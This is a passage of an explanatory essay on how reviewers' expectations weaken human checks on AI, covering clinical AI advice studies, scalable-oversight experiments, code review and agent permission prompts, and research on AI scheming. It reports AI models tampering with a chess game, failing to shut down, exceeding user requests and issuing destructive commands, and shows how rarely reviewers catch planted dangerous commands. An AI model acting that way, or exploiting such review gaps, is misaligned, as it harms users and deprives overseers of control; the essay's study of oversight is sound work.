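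Some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI, since an expert who says 24% one week may say 27% the next. The AI also seems to have helped overall. The average error fell from 13.6 percentage points in the first round to 11.7 with the AI when there was no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one. Practice may have contributed, because everyone used the AI in the second round.

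Reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 each. But the final estimates in those cases missed the true value by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had reported the same pattern in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, and found that reliance in these cases was also higher under the countdown, at 0.65 compared with 0.58. With only 19 cases in each group and widely varying errors, the difference in average error could be due to chance.

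More experienced experts relied less on the AI. In the 2026 paper's model, the gap between those with under five years' experience and those with over 15 was about 0.18 on the reliance scale, though only two participants were in the first group. Relying less on the AI protects experts from bad advice, but it also means they benefit less from good advice.

### Agreement on a wrong diagnosis

Research on yes-or-no decisions has found that doctors rarely change a wrong answer when an AI agrees with it. Rosbach and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Rosenbacke in which physicians judged the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none revised a wrong decision that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

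As in the melanoma study by Wies and colleagues, many of these physicians might have stayed wrong without the AI. To measure the AI's effect, researchers would need to compare them with physicians who reviewed their decisions without AI.

*AI and XAI second opinion* uses simulations to argue that false confirmation is likely to be pervasive in clinical practice. Its abstract says that these errors reduce diagnostic accuracy "to between 5% and 30%". This may mean a reduction by that amount, since accuracy of 5% to 30% would be worse than guessing on most yes-or-no questions. A simulation depends on its designers' assumptions about doctors and cannot show how doctors really respond.

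Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied psychologists deciding how urgently people needed mental healthcare. They trusted an AI's recommendations more, and were more willing to accept them, when the recommendations matched their own judgment. According to Rosbach and colleagues, psychologists who rated their expertise highly were especially sceptical of recommendations that differed from their judgment.

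*'Just like I thought'* reports the same pattern among police officers, who followed AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment and kept that judgment when the recommendations contradicted it, even if they were well explained.

Such results show that people do not follow AI blindly, but they are weaker evidence of bias. People who trust their judgment will accept a recommendation they agree with more readily than one they think is wrong. If they are usually right, the AI's agreement with them is also a reasonable sign that it is right in that case.

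### Counting the same evidence twice

An AI's agreement is less reassuring if it tends to make the same mistakes as the doctor, as with two people reading the same display. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 6% of the cases where they agree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 14%. A doctor who assumes the errors are independent when they are correlated this way will be too confident, even if she has no wish to defend her first opinion.

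Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists make this mistake. Their November 2025 revision describes 227 radiologists who judged the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimate and with and without the patient's clinical history. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five specialists.

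The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its estimates moved towards them, but on average their accuracy did not improve. The AI helped when they were unsure, but made them less accurate when they had been confident that nothing was wrong or when its estimate was in the middle range. The clinical history did improve their accuracy, perhaps because it contained information that was not in the image.

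To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule to the radiologists who had judged the same patient with and without the AI:

posterior odds = (radiologist's own odds)^*d* × (AI's likelihood ratio)^*b*

A radiologist who used both sources correctly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for *b*, the weight on the AI's evidence, and 0.87 for *d*, the weight on the radiologist's own assessment, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI's estimate is eight times as likely if there is an abnormality as if there isn't. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, she should raise her probability to 67%. With the fitted weights, and ignoring any constant in the model, she would raise it only to 34%.

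The model also fitted best under the assumption that radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This can lead them to raise their estimate of a patient's risk when they should lower it, or the reverse. In a hypothetical example, 10% of patients have a condition, and the AI puts one patient's chance at 30%. With no other evidence, a radiologist should raise their estimate above 10%. But a radiologist who has already studied the same image and put the chance at 60% may need to lower theirs. By the researchers' estimate, treating the AI's evidence as independent implied a change in the wrong direction in 21.5% of assessments, and in those cases seeing the AI's estimate made radiologists less accurate.

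This could explain false confirmation without assuming that people favour their own opinions. A radiologist who sees a shadow, then learns that the AI responded to the same shadow, may count it twice as evidence. The model gives the AI's advice the same weight whether it agrees or disagrees with her, and a more flexible version produced similar decisions. This is some evidence against a large extra preference for matching advice, though the researchers did not test for one directly.

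The AI in this experiment, CheXpert, dates from 2019. A more accurate system would share fewer errors with doctors because it would make fewer. But doctors would have more reason to trust it when it agreed with them, so they might be less likely to catch the errors that remained.

### Explanations that reassure

Many medical AIs explain their advice, partly so that doctors can spot mistakes. An explanation could also give a doctor new reasons for what she already believes.

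In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) tested a tool that advises whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. Twenty-three clinicians decided whether to admit five invented patients with only the tool's score and recommendation. For five more, they also saw a chart of the features behind the score and a plot comparing the patient with earlier patients.

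Clinicians who agreed with the tool took a median of 48 seconds without the explanation and 38 seconds with it. Those who disagreed took 61 seconds without it and 84 with it, though this second difference was not statistically significant. Wysocki and colleagues thought the faster agreement might reflect confirmation bias, and that thinking longer about disagreements might be beneficial.

Both readings are uncertain. Clinicians always saw the explained cases second, when they had more practice and may have wanted to finish. The researchers also did not record what clinicians thought before seeing the recommendation, so "agreement" meant only that the final decision matched it. Some clinicians counted as agreeing may have started with a different view and followed the tool.

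Rosbach and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that clinicians used explanations to justify their initial decisions and kept those decisions when explanations contradicted them. But Wysocki and colleagues attribute that finding to an earlier study. When the tool agreed with their own participants, 22% felt more reassured with the explanation than without it, and 35% felt less reassured.

In two of the ten cases, the tool wrongly advised sending the patient home because it did not account for complications of cancer treatment. Fifteen of the 23 clinicians followed this advice when it had no explanation, and 11 followed it when it had one. The explanation may have helped, but the two cases involved different patients, and a difference of four people is small.

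Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that software usually produces such explanations after the prediction, as an approximation of how the model reached it, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may therefore raise a doctor's trust without helping her tell right answers from wrong ones.

### When doctors defer to the AI

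In other experiments, doctors followed an AI rather than defending their own views. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

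Sánchez reports that the least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did so for 82.3% and 45.5%, respectively.

These results are not directly comparable with the pathologists' 7%, which is a share of all consultations, while the mammography figures cover only the cases with wrong advice. The radiologists also did not record their own opinion first, so a wrong answer does not necessarily mean they had abandoned a right one. Some may have used the suggestion to settle a case they were unsure about. The pathologists had judged each image two weeks earlier, although they may not have remembered their answers.

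Dratsch and colleagues also had the AI give wrong answers much more often than a system in clinical use would, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Their study is good evidence that even experienced radiologists can be misled, but it does not show how often this happens in hospitals.

An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. A reader who already thinks a scan is normal may take the lack of a prompt as confirmation, but the fall suggests that it also led readers to miss cancers they would otherwise have found. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

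Physicians also defer to wrong advice from people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. An older meta-analysis, cited by Rosbach and colleagues (2026), found that wrong advice from decision-support systems raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%.

The largest recent trial, MASAI in Sweden, is more encouraging about AI as a whole. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial did not track how radiologists changed their minds, so we cannot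 tell from these figures how many of the missed cancers a radiologist and the AI had both judged to be harmless.

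## Human review of AI answers when the reviewer expects a particular one

Medical AIs that read scans mostly give doctors a percentage or a category. A language model can also write out its reasons, and a reviewer can ask it to defend them. This might make its mistakes easier to catch, but it might also make a wrong answer more convincing. This matters to AI developers because they use people's judgments of a model's answers to train and test it. Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*, or how people can supervise a system that may have more knowledge than they do.

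In two experiments on this problem, Recchia and colleagues told reviewers that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", so every reviewer began with an expectation about the machine.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

In the first experiment, 192 people from an online recruitment site each answered four difficult two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave their answer as a probability, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The instructions suggested ways to cross-examine the model, such as first asking for the relevant facts or asking separately whether each answer was true or false. The researchers had already asked the model each question directly, and it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

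Participants were right 55% of the time on their own, little better than guessing, and 71% of the time after questioning the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted the answers it gave when asked directly.

The average probability participants gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81, and most of this rise was reasonable. With only two possible answers, an answer from a model that is right three times in four has a likelihood ratio of 3, which by Bayes' rule should raise 0.53 to 0.77. Participants overshot this figure only slightly, though they did not know the model's exact record.

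They were less good at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. When it was wrong, they still moved towards its answer, but less, multiplying the odds by about 2.2 instead of 4.5. They gave the right final answer in 72 (38%) of the 192 cases where the model was wrong. Their overall score of 71% means that they also rejected the model's correct answer on roughly 100 (18%) of the other 576 questions, which is more than the number of wrong answers they corrected.

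Even the 38% figure overstates how well their questioning worked. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had previously got the question wrong. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies or used the replies to work out the answer. These 40 are good evidence that questioning a model can work. But Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently mistaken or good at deceiving people.

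Half of the participants read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers before the conversation. The researchers hoped this would weaken confirmation bias. Reading the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but these participants did better on the questions the model got wrong. The improvement on those questions comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

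The arguments also made people move less towards the model's answer. Those who read them multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about 2.9 on average, close to the 3 that its record justified, while the others multiplied the odds by about 5. Yet the group without the arguments gave slightly more accurate probabilities. Recchia and colleagues suggest that this group benefited from trusting a model that was usually right more than the other group did.

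In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits participants answering what they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works as long as people can answer questions that the model gets wrong, so it will help less as models become more accurate.

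### Twenty minutes of research

In the second experiment, reviewers had more time and could check the model's claims elsewhere. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, they first gave a probability for each possible answer. They then read a detailed answer by GPT-4 and revised their probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without any other AI, and revised their probabilities again. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

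Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One problem was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two options that differed by a single word. Reviewers with the list were told to look up both words. Many lists were less useful, and experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to help.

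The lists did not improve accuracy. Freelancers who had them were right 73% of the time, and those who did not were right 74% of the time. In the first of two waves of recruits, the lists seemed to do slight harm, perhaps because people spent their time on unhelpful questions. This difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer and let people stop before 20 minutes if they had reached a conclusion.

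Freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong. Someone who weighs evidence correctly can be misled on a particular question, but over many questions, research should lower their average confidence in wrong answers. The rise therefore suggests that the freelancers misjudged what they found.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that people grew more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. For example, a reviewer might confirm that the model had translated "at the funeral" correctly and then feel surer of its choice of verb. Reviewers may also have counted the same evidence twice. If GPT-4 had learned a mistake from a web page, a reviewer who found a similar page would be wrong to treat it as independent support.

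To separate these explanations, a study would need to have people research the same questions after seeing different answers or none. Recchia and colleagues had ten people answer the questions using only web searches. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as the people who had GPT-4's help. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 of the others, and two scored lower than almost all of them. The ten were not part of the randomised experiment and are too few to give a precise average, but their results suggest that seeing the model's answer pulled both strong and weak participants towards the model's score of 75%.

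Both experiments used models from 2023, which were much less capable than current ones. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder for a non-expert to find. The researchers also did not put anyone under stress. Participants in the first experiment spent about seven minutes on each question, and the freelancers had even longer. The experiments are therefore evidence about expectation alone, and they suggest that reviewers can miss errors even when they are not rushed.

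### Physicians with faulty advice from ChatGPT

Experts might resist wrong answers better than freelancers who know nothing about surgery. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this in mid-2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included critically evaluating AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggested diagnoses. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

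Doctors who received only sound suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some faulty ones scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. But these averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in first-choice accuracy on the other three was about 29 percentage points.

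This is good evidence that wrong advice from a language model can mislead trained doctors, even when they are free to ignore it. The role of their expectations is less clear, because the results do not separate doctors who gave up a right diagnosis from those whose own mistake the AI had confirmed or those who had no firm opinion. Everyone could consult the AI, so the trial also can't show whether faulty advice was worse than none.

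When reviewers see an AI's answer may affect how much they defer to it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to a language model if they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. The researchers had expected this of laypeople but were surprised to find it so clearly in physicians.

Evidence from a real clinic is more reassuring. In the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors received a language model's assessment of a patient. Researchers who tried to tell from the notes which doctors had received one did barely better than chance. The doctors' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans also didn't differ significantly between the two groups. The doctors evidently didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but they may have ignored them, or the model may have written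 much the same as they would have written anyway. The comparison doesn't show what the doctors did when the model was wrong.

### Code review and permission prompts

Programmers now review a lot of code written by AI, and their expectations about its author can affect how they read it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. The researchers labelled some passages as written by an AI tool, although people had written all the code. Each passage carried the label for some reviewers but not for others, so any difference came from what reviewers believed.

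Reviewers spent longer looking at code labelled as machine-written, up to 60% longer for the more complex passages, but the distance their eyes jumped between one point and the next did not change. Short jumps usually mean close reading and long ones mean skimming, so Khojah and colleagues concluded that reviewers gave the labelled code more time without reading it more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not measure how many each reviewer found, so the extra time may have helped. It at least shows that people do not automatically relax when they think a machine did the work.

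Reviewers have much less time to think when they supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents ask for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on these requests with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen at least 50 requests.

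We would expect this decline if each harmless request made people more confident that the next would be harmless too. They may also have grown tired or got into the habit of clicking. The testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. None of the testers were working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user.

Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Human review would have added little, since people refused only six of the 116 commands the check let through.

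The company also reports that real users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. It sees this as a sign of reflexive clicking, but most requests are probably safe, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence because the right answer there was always to refuse.

Other studies found higher rates of refusal. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people who did not work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of these seven and 94.1% of the actions the task required. Approval rates for the seven ranged from 88% for a phone call to the airport to 21% for a public post saying the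 user was travelling. Some participants probably understood the phone call and thought it helpful, so not every approval was a misreading.

#### What the prompt leaves out

A reviewer can also approve a harmful action because the request doesn't contain the information she needs. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and asks permission to send it to the auditor. The request shows the right recipient and a harmless-looking file name but not the file's contents, so even a reviewer who expected nothing in particular might approve it.

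In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the user's original instructions and a record of what the agent had done approved between 24% and 33%, depending on the layout. They also refused more of the safe requests, 13% to 14% compared with 8%.

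Signal detection theory helps separate the two changes. Sensitivity (*d′*) rose from about 1.3 with the ordinary prompt to about 1.8 with the best layout, so the extra information helped people tell unsafe requests from safe ones. Their criterion for refusing also fell, from 0.75 to 0.19, so they refused more readily. Lack of information therefore explains part of the problem with ordinary prompts, but people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests when they were shown all the facts.

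Reports of damage to users' files suggest a similar mixture of causes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do, with some reports involving both. Someone who has turned on automatic approval isn't misreading anything, although an expectation that the agent is safe may have influenced that choice. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that how closely they watched an agent depended on the risk, their trust in it, the time they had and how tired they were.

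### Researchers who expect misbehaviour

Some reviewers expect an AI to behave badly. Safety researchers test models for *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers worried about scheming may see it in outputs that have a simpler explanation. All of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. They want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

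"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research into AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as a new phrase, but she might have been signing separately for the water and the bird. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to prove that apes could learn language, recorded and analysed his sessions with a chimpanzee called Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

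Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in a study of AI models playing chess against a powerful program. The study counted an unexpected move as a possible attempt to "hack" the game because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but the model could simply have played badly. They still accept the study's main claim about OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games. That behaviour is much harder to explain as a poor move.

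Many of the tests also lacked a suitable comparison. In some, researchers told a model to finish a task at all costs and then told it to shut down. The model may have failed to shut down because it was wavering between the two instructions, even though the failure sounds alarming. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless subject, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model wavered just as often, the first result would be weak evidence of a desire to survive.

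These are good reasons to doubt particular findings, but they are only indirect evidence that expectation caused the mistakes. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the papers and that its members already believed advanced AI might be near. Nobody measured how those beliefs affected the members' reading of outputs. A direct test would give the same transcripts to readers with different expectations and hide which experimental condition each transcript came from.

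Sceptics have expectations too. Someone convinced that models only follow instructions can explain away almost any transcript by finding an instruction that might have prompted it. Because overlooking scheming could do far more harm than investigating a false alarm, there is a case for investigating even weak signs of it, though this doesn't justify reporting a weak result as a strong one.

An agent's motive matters less to someone approving its actions. Anthropic describes a session in which its model tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of its computing system, which would have destroyed work in progress. A reviewer should refuse such a command whether the model issued it by mistake or meant to cause harm.

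### From radar screens to AI answers

Writers on AI often use research on older machines to argue that human review will fail. For example, the US health agency AHRQ draws on studies of automation to warn that people will not always review AI output effectively and consistently.

1. Reviewers hold expectations about an AI and its answers.
2. These expectations distort how they read the answers.
3. Workload makes the distortion worse.
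4. Human review is therefore a weaker check than it looks.

A reviewer's expectation is knowledge rather than bias when it is based on a good record. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment would have done better by deferring to the model every time. Doctors may sometimes be in the same position. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians who could use a language model and 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with the model probably lost accuracy by relying on it too little.

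Deferring to a model with a good record can be rational, so reviewers may not be to blame for it, but a reviewer who always defers catches no errors. The model's record also may not apply to the case at hand. A model that is right about most medical cases may be much less reliable about a rare disease, and the reviewer can't tell this from its overall record.

The second premise relies on evidence from machines that people could not question. An operator on the Vincennes could only reread the altitude on the console. A reviewer can ask a language model for its sources, look them up, or run its code. The 40 successful conversations in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment show that this is a real advantage, but it is limited. A model's defence of its own answer is not independent evidence, and the freelancers who consulted independent sources still became more confident in wrong answers.

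In the experiments on language models, reviewers seem to have understood the answers but failed to discover that they were wrong. None of the experiments found anyone reporting the opposite of what was displayed, as the inquiry thought had happened on the Vincennes. The closer parallel in the older research is with Skitka's students, who stopped checking their gauges because an automated aid usually told them when to look. Fluent writing might make this kind of reliance worse, but Sánchez found no study that had tested this directly.

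There is less evidence for the third premise. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many requests, and practitioners say they watch agents less closely when tired or short of time. But none of these studies assigned some reviewers a heavy workload and others a light one, and none made reviewers afraid. Experiments on time pressure in other kinds of work had mixed results. Recchia and colleagues' reviewers made many errors without any such pressure, so the conclusion may be true even if this premise is false.

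Busy reviewers may also save their attention for what matters most. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans it proposes. A bad plan can waste hours, so it makes sense to read plans more carefully. The strategy fails when a dangerous request looks routine, as the planted commands did to most testers.

The first two premises are reasonably well supported if "distort" includes failing to check as well as misreading. Together they make it likely that reviewers will miss many errors. Whether review is still worth having depends on how many errors there are, how many good outputs the reviewer rejects, and how much harm each mistake does.

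### When a weak review is worth having

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 30% of the wrong ones, or 15, and misses 35. She also rejects 2% of the 950 correct ones, which is 19. If every output she wrongly rejects ends up as a mistake, there are now 35 + 19 = 54 errors, four more than before the review.

A false-rejection rate of 2% sounds low, but it applies to 19 times as many outputs as the catch rate does. If a proportion *e* of outputs is wrong, and the reviewer catches a proportion *c* of these and rejects a proportion *f* of the correct ones, review reduces the number of errors only if

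*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

In this case the left side is 15 and the right side is 19. The two sides would be equal if the reviewer caught 38% of the errors, or if 6.25% of the outputs were wrong instead of 5%. As the AI gets better, it becomes harder for her to improve on it. Of the 34 outputs she rejects, 19 are right, so she would do better to check her rejections again than to treat them as final.

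The result can change if a missed error does more harm than a wrongly rejected output. If a wrong rejection does 1 unit of harm and a missed error does *k* units, the total harm is 50*k* without review and 35*k* + 19 with it. Ignoring the reviewer's time, review is then worthwhile when *k* is more than about 1.3. If *k* is 10, review lowers the total from 500 to 369. That reduction of 131 also has to outweigh the time spent reading 1,000 outputs, so the burden of reading each one must be less than about an eighth of the harm of a wrong rejection.

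The reviewer's expectation affects this calculation by moving her criterion. The table compares her with two other reviewers who are equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones (*d′* is about 1.5 for all three). One strongly expects the AI to be right, and the other suspects it is wrong.

| | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected | Total errors | Cost if a missed error counts as 10 |
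|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | 50 | 500 |
| Trusting reviewer | 15% | 0.5% | 47 | 430 |
| Original reviewer | 30% | 2% | 54 | 369 |
| Suspicious reviewer | 60% | 10% | 115 | 295 |

The trusting reviewer misses most of the errors but leaves the fewest mistakes in total. The suspicious reviewer leaves more than twice as many, but is the best choice when missing an error is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct answer. Expecting the AI to be right can therefore help or harm, even if it changes how the reviewer reads each output in exactly the same way.

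Real reviewers also reject good outputs. If 50 of 1,000 requests were bad, approving them all would produce 50 mistakes. Reviewers with the refusal rates that Yan found would make 76, and those with the rates that Hossain and colleagues found for an ordinary prompt would make 107. For review to be worthwhile, a missed error would have to do at least 1.9 times as much harm as a wrong refusal in the first case and 3.5 times as much in the second. These figures are rough, because more than a third of the requests in both studies were bad, and people would probably refuse fewer good ones if bad ones were rare. But refusing a safe action often causes only a short delay, while sending a confidential file to the wrong person can't be undone, so missed errors at permission prompts could easily be harmful enough to justify review.

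Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that when the AI was better than people at a task, people working with the AI usually did worse than the AI alone. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone. The trade magazine Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone, which the magazine attributes partly to experts overriding accurate advice. However, such comparisons usually count all errors equally, so they can make human review look worse than it is where missed errors are the main danger.

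When dangers are very rare, the main drawback of human review may be the time it takes. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and a reviewer catches 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's testers did. She would have to read about 74,000 requests to stop one dangerous command, or about 100 hours of work at five seconds per request. That would be worthwhile to save a company's customer records, but not to save a temporary file.

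## Measures against expectation-driven misreading, and how well they work

A reviewer who refuses more commands overall can stop more dangerous ones, but she will also block more safe ones. A better remedy would help her tell the two apart. Some remedies change a machine's display or advice, while others change how people work and train.

### Displays that show what has changed

In the US Department of Defense inquiry, Rear Admiral Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude directly on the large Aegis screens and find a way to make the IFF range gate follow the aircraft an operator had selected. Admiral Crowe wanted the Navy to look at labelling aircraft on those screens as "ascending" or "descending". After watching a partial reconstruction of the shootdown on a mock-up of the system with the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, Crowe concluded that a captain should not have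 to look back and forth between displays for vital data.

If the range gate had moved with the airliner, the identification supervisor would probably not have attached a code from the airfield to it. A moving gate works whatever an operator expects, though it could still pick up a reply from an aircraft close to the hooked one. A label such as "ascending" would spare operators from remembering the last altitude, and nobody could mistake it for a range in miles, but it would add clutter to screens that already showed many tracks. The inquiry proposed these changes without testing them.

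Crowe also wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports, such as a falling altitude, especially when they reached the captain just before he fired. On the Vincennes the check would have taken one look at a console, but someone would have had to remember the rule during a gun battle.

#### The TADMUS displays

The attack on the USS Stark and the USS Vincennes's shootdown of an airliner, Flight 655, led the Navy to set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes the two ships' opposite mistakes. The Stark's captain took an approaching aircraft to be harmless and held his fire, and sailors died when it attacked. A display that only made crews slower to believe in an attack would not have helped the Stark, though it might have saved Flight 655.

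Hutchins and colleagues estimated that an officer with complete data would use about twelve variables to identify an aircraft and judge its intent. The officer might have to assess several aircraft at once, and two or three variables are rarely enough. For example, an aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally not a threat and one below 10,000 feet is more likely to be one, but many fly in between, as Flight 655 did when the missiles hit it.

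The programme's prototype display therefore showed how an aircraft's altitude and range had changed over time, and listed the evidence for and against treating it as a threat. Experienced officers seem to judge an aircraft by matching it to patterns they know or by building a story that explains the data, and the designers based the display on this. That should make it quick to use, but it may also help an officer who already believes he is under attack build a story that supports that belief. Showing the evidence against a threat partly guards against this.

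Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, found that existing systems did not serve experienced officers well in simulated missions close to shore. They then tested a prototype decision support system with eight expert teams. With it, the teams spent less time asking one another to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

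These results are encouraging for a small experiment, but they do not directly show that officers misread less often. An increase in defensive actions is an improvement only if teams do not also take more of them against harmless aircraft. The experiment also tested the whole display at once, so it cannot show how much the altitude history helped.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer who records her own answer before seeing the AI's can't have based it on the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this procedure with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. The radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each showed. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions from the start. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing them and could then revise it.

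The first two rows of the table cover only findings on which experts were likely to agree, because the correct answers were most reliable for these.

| | AI shown from the start | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 96% | 94% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 38% | 34% |
| Average time per image | about 190 seconds | about 190 seconds |
| Wanted a second opinion after reporting a finding the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |

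Radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. With so few participants, the differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. The difference was clearer across all findings, where agreement was 91% among those who saw the AI's judgment from the start and 89% among those who judged first.

Judging before they saw the AI's advice did not noticeably increase the time the radiologists spent, which surprised the researchers. But after seeing the advice, the radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and they revised about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better to change more answers. They may have been defending their first opinions or reluctant to reopen a long form they had just completed.

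Seeing the AI's flags first made less difference when a finding was critical to the animal's health. Radiologists reported 67% of the critical findings that the AI flagged if they saw the flags from the start, and 65% if they made their own judgement first. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Perhaps radiologists looked harder for themselves when a mistake could be fatal. The researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the results.

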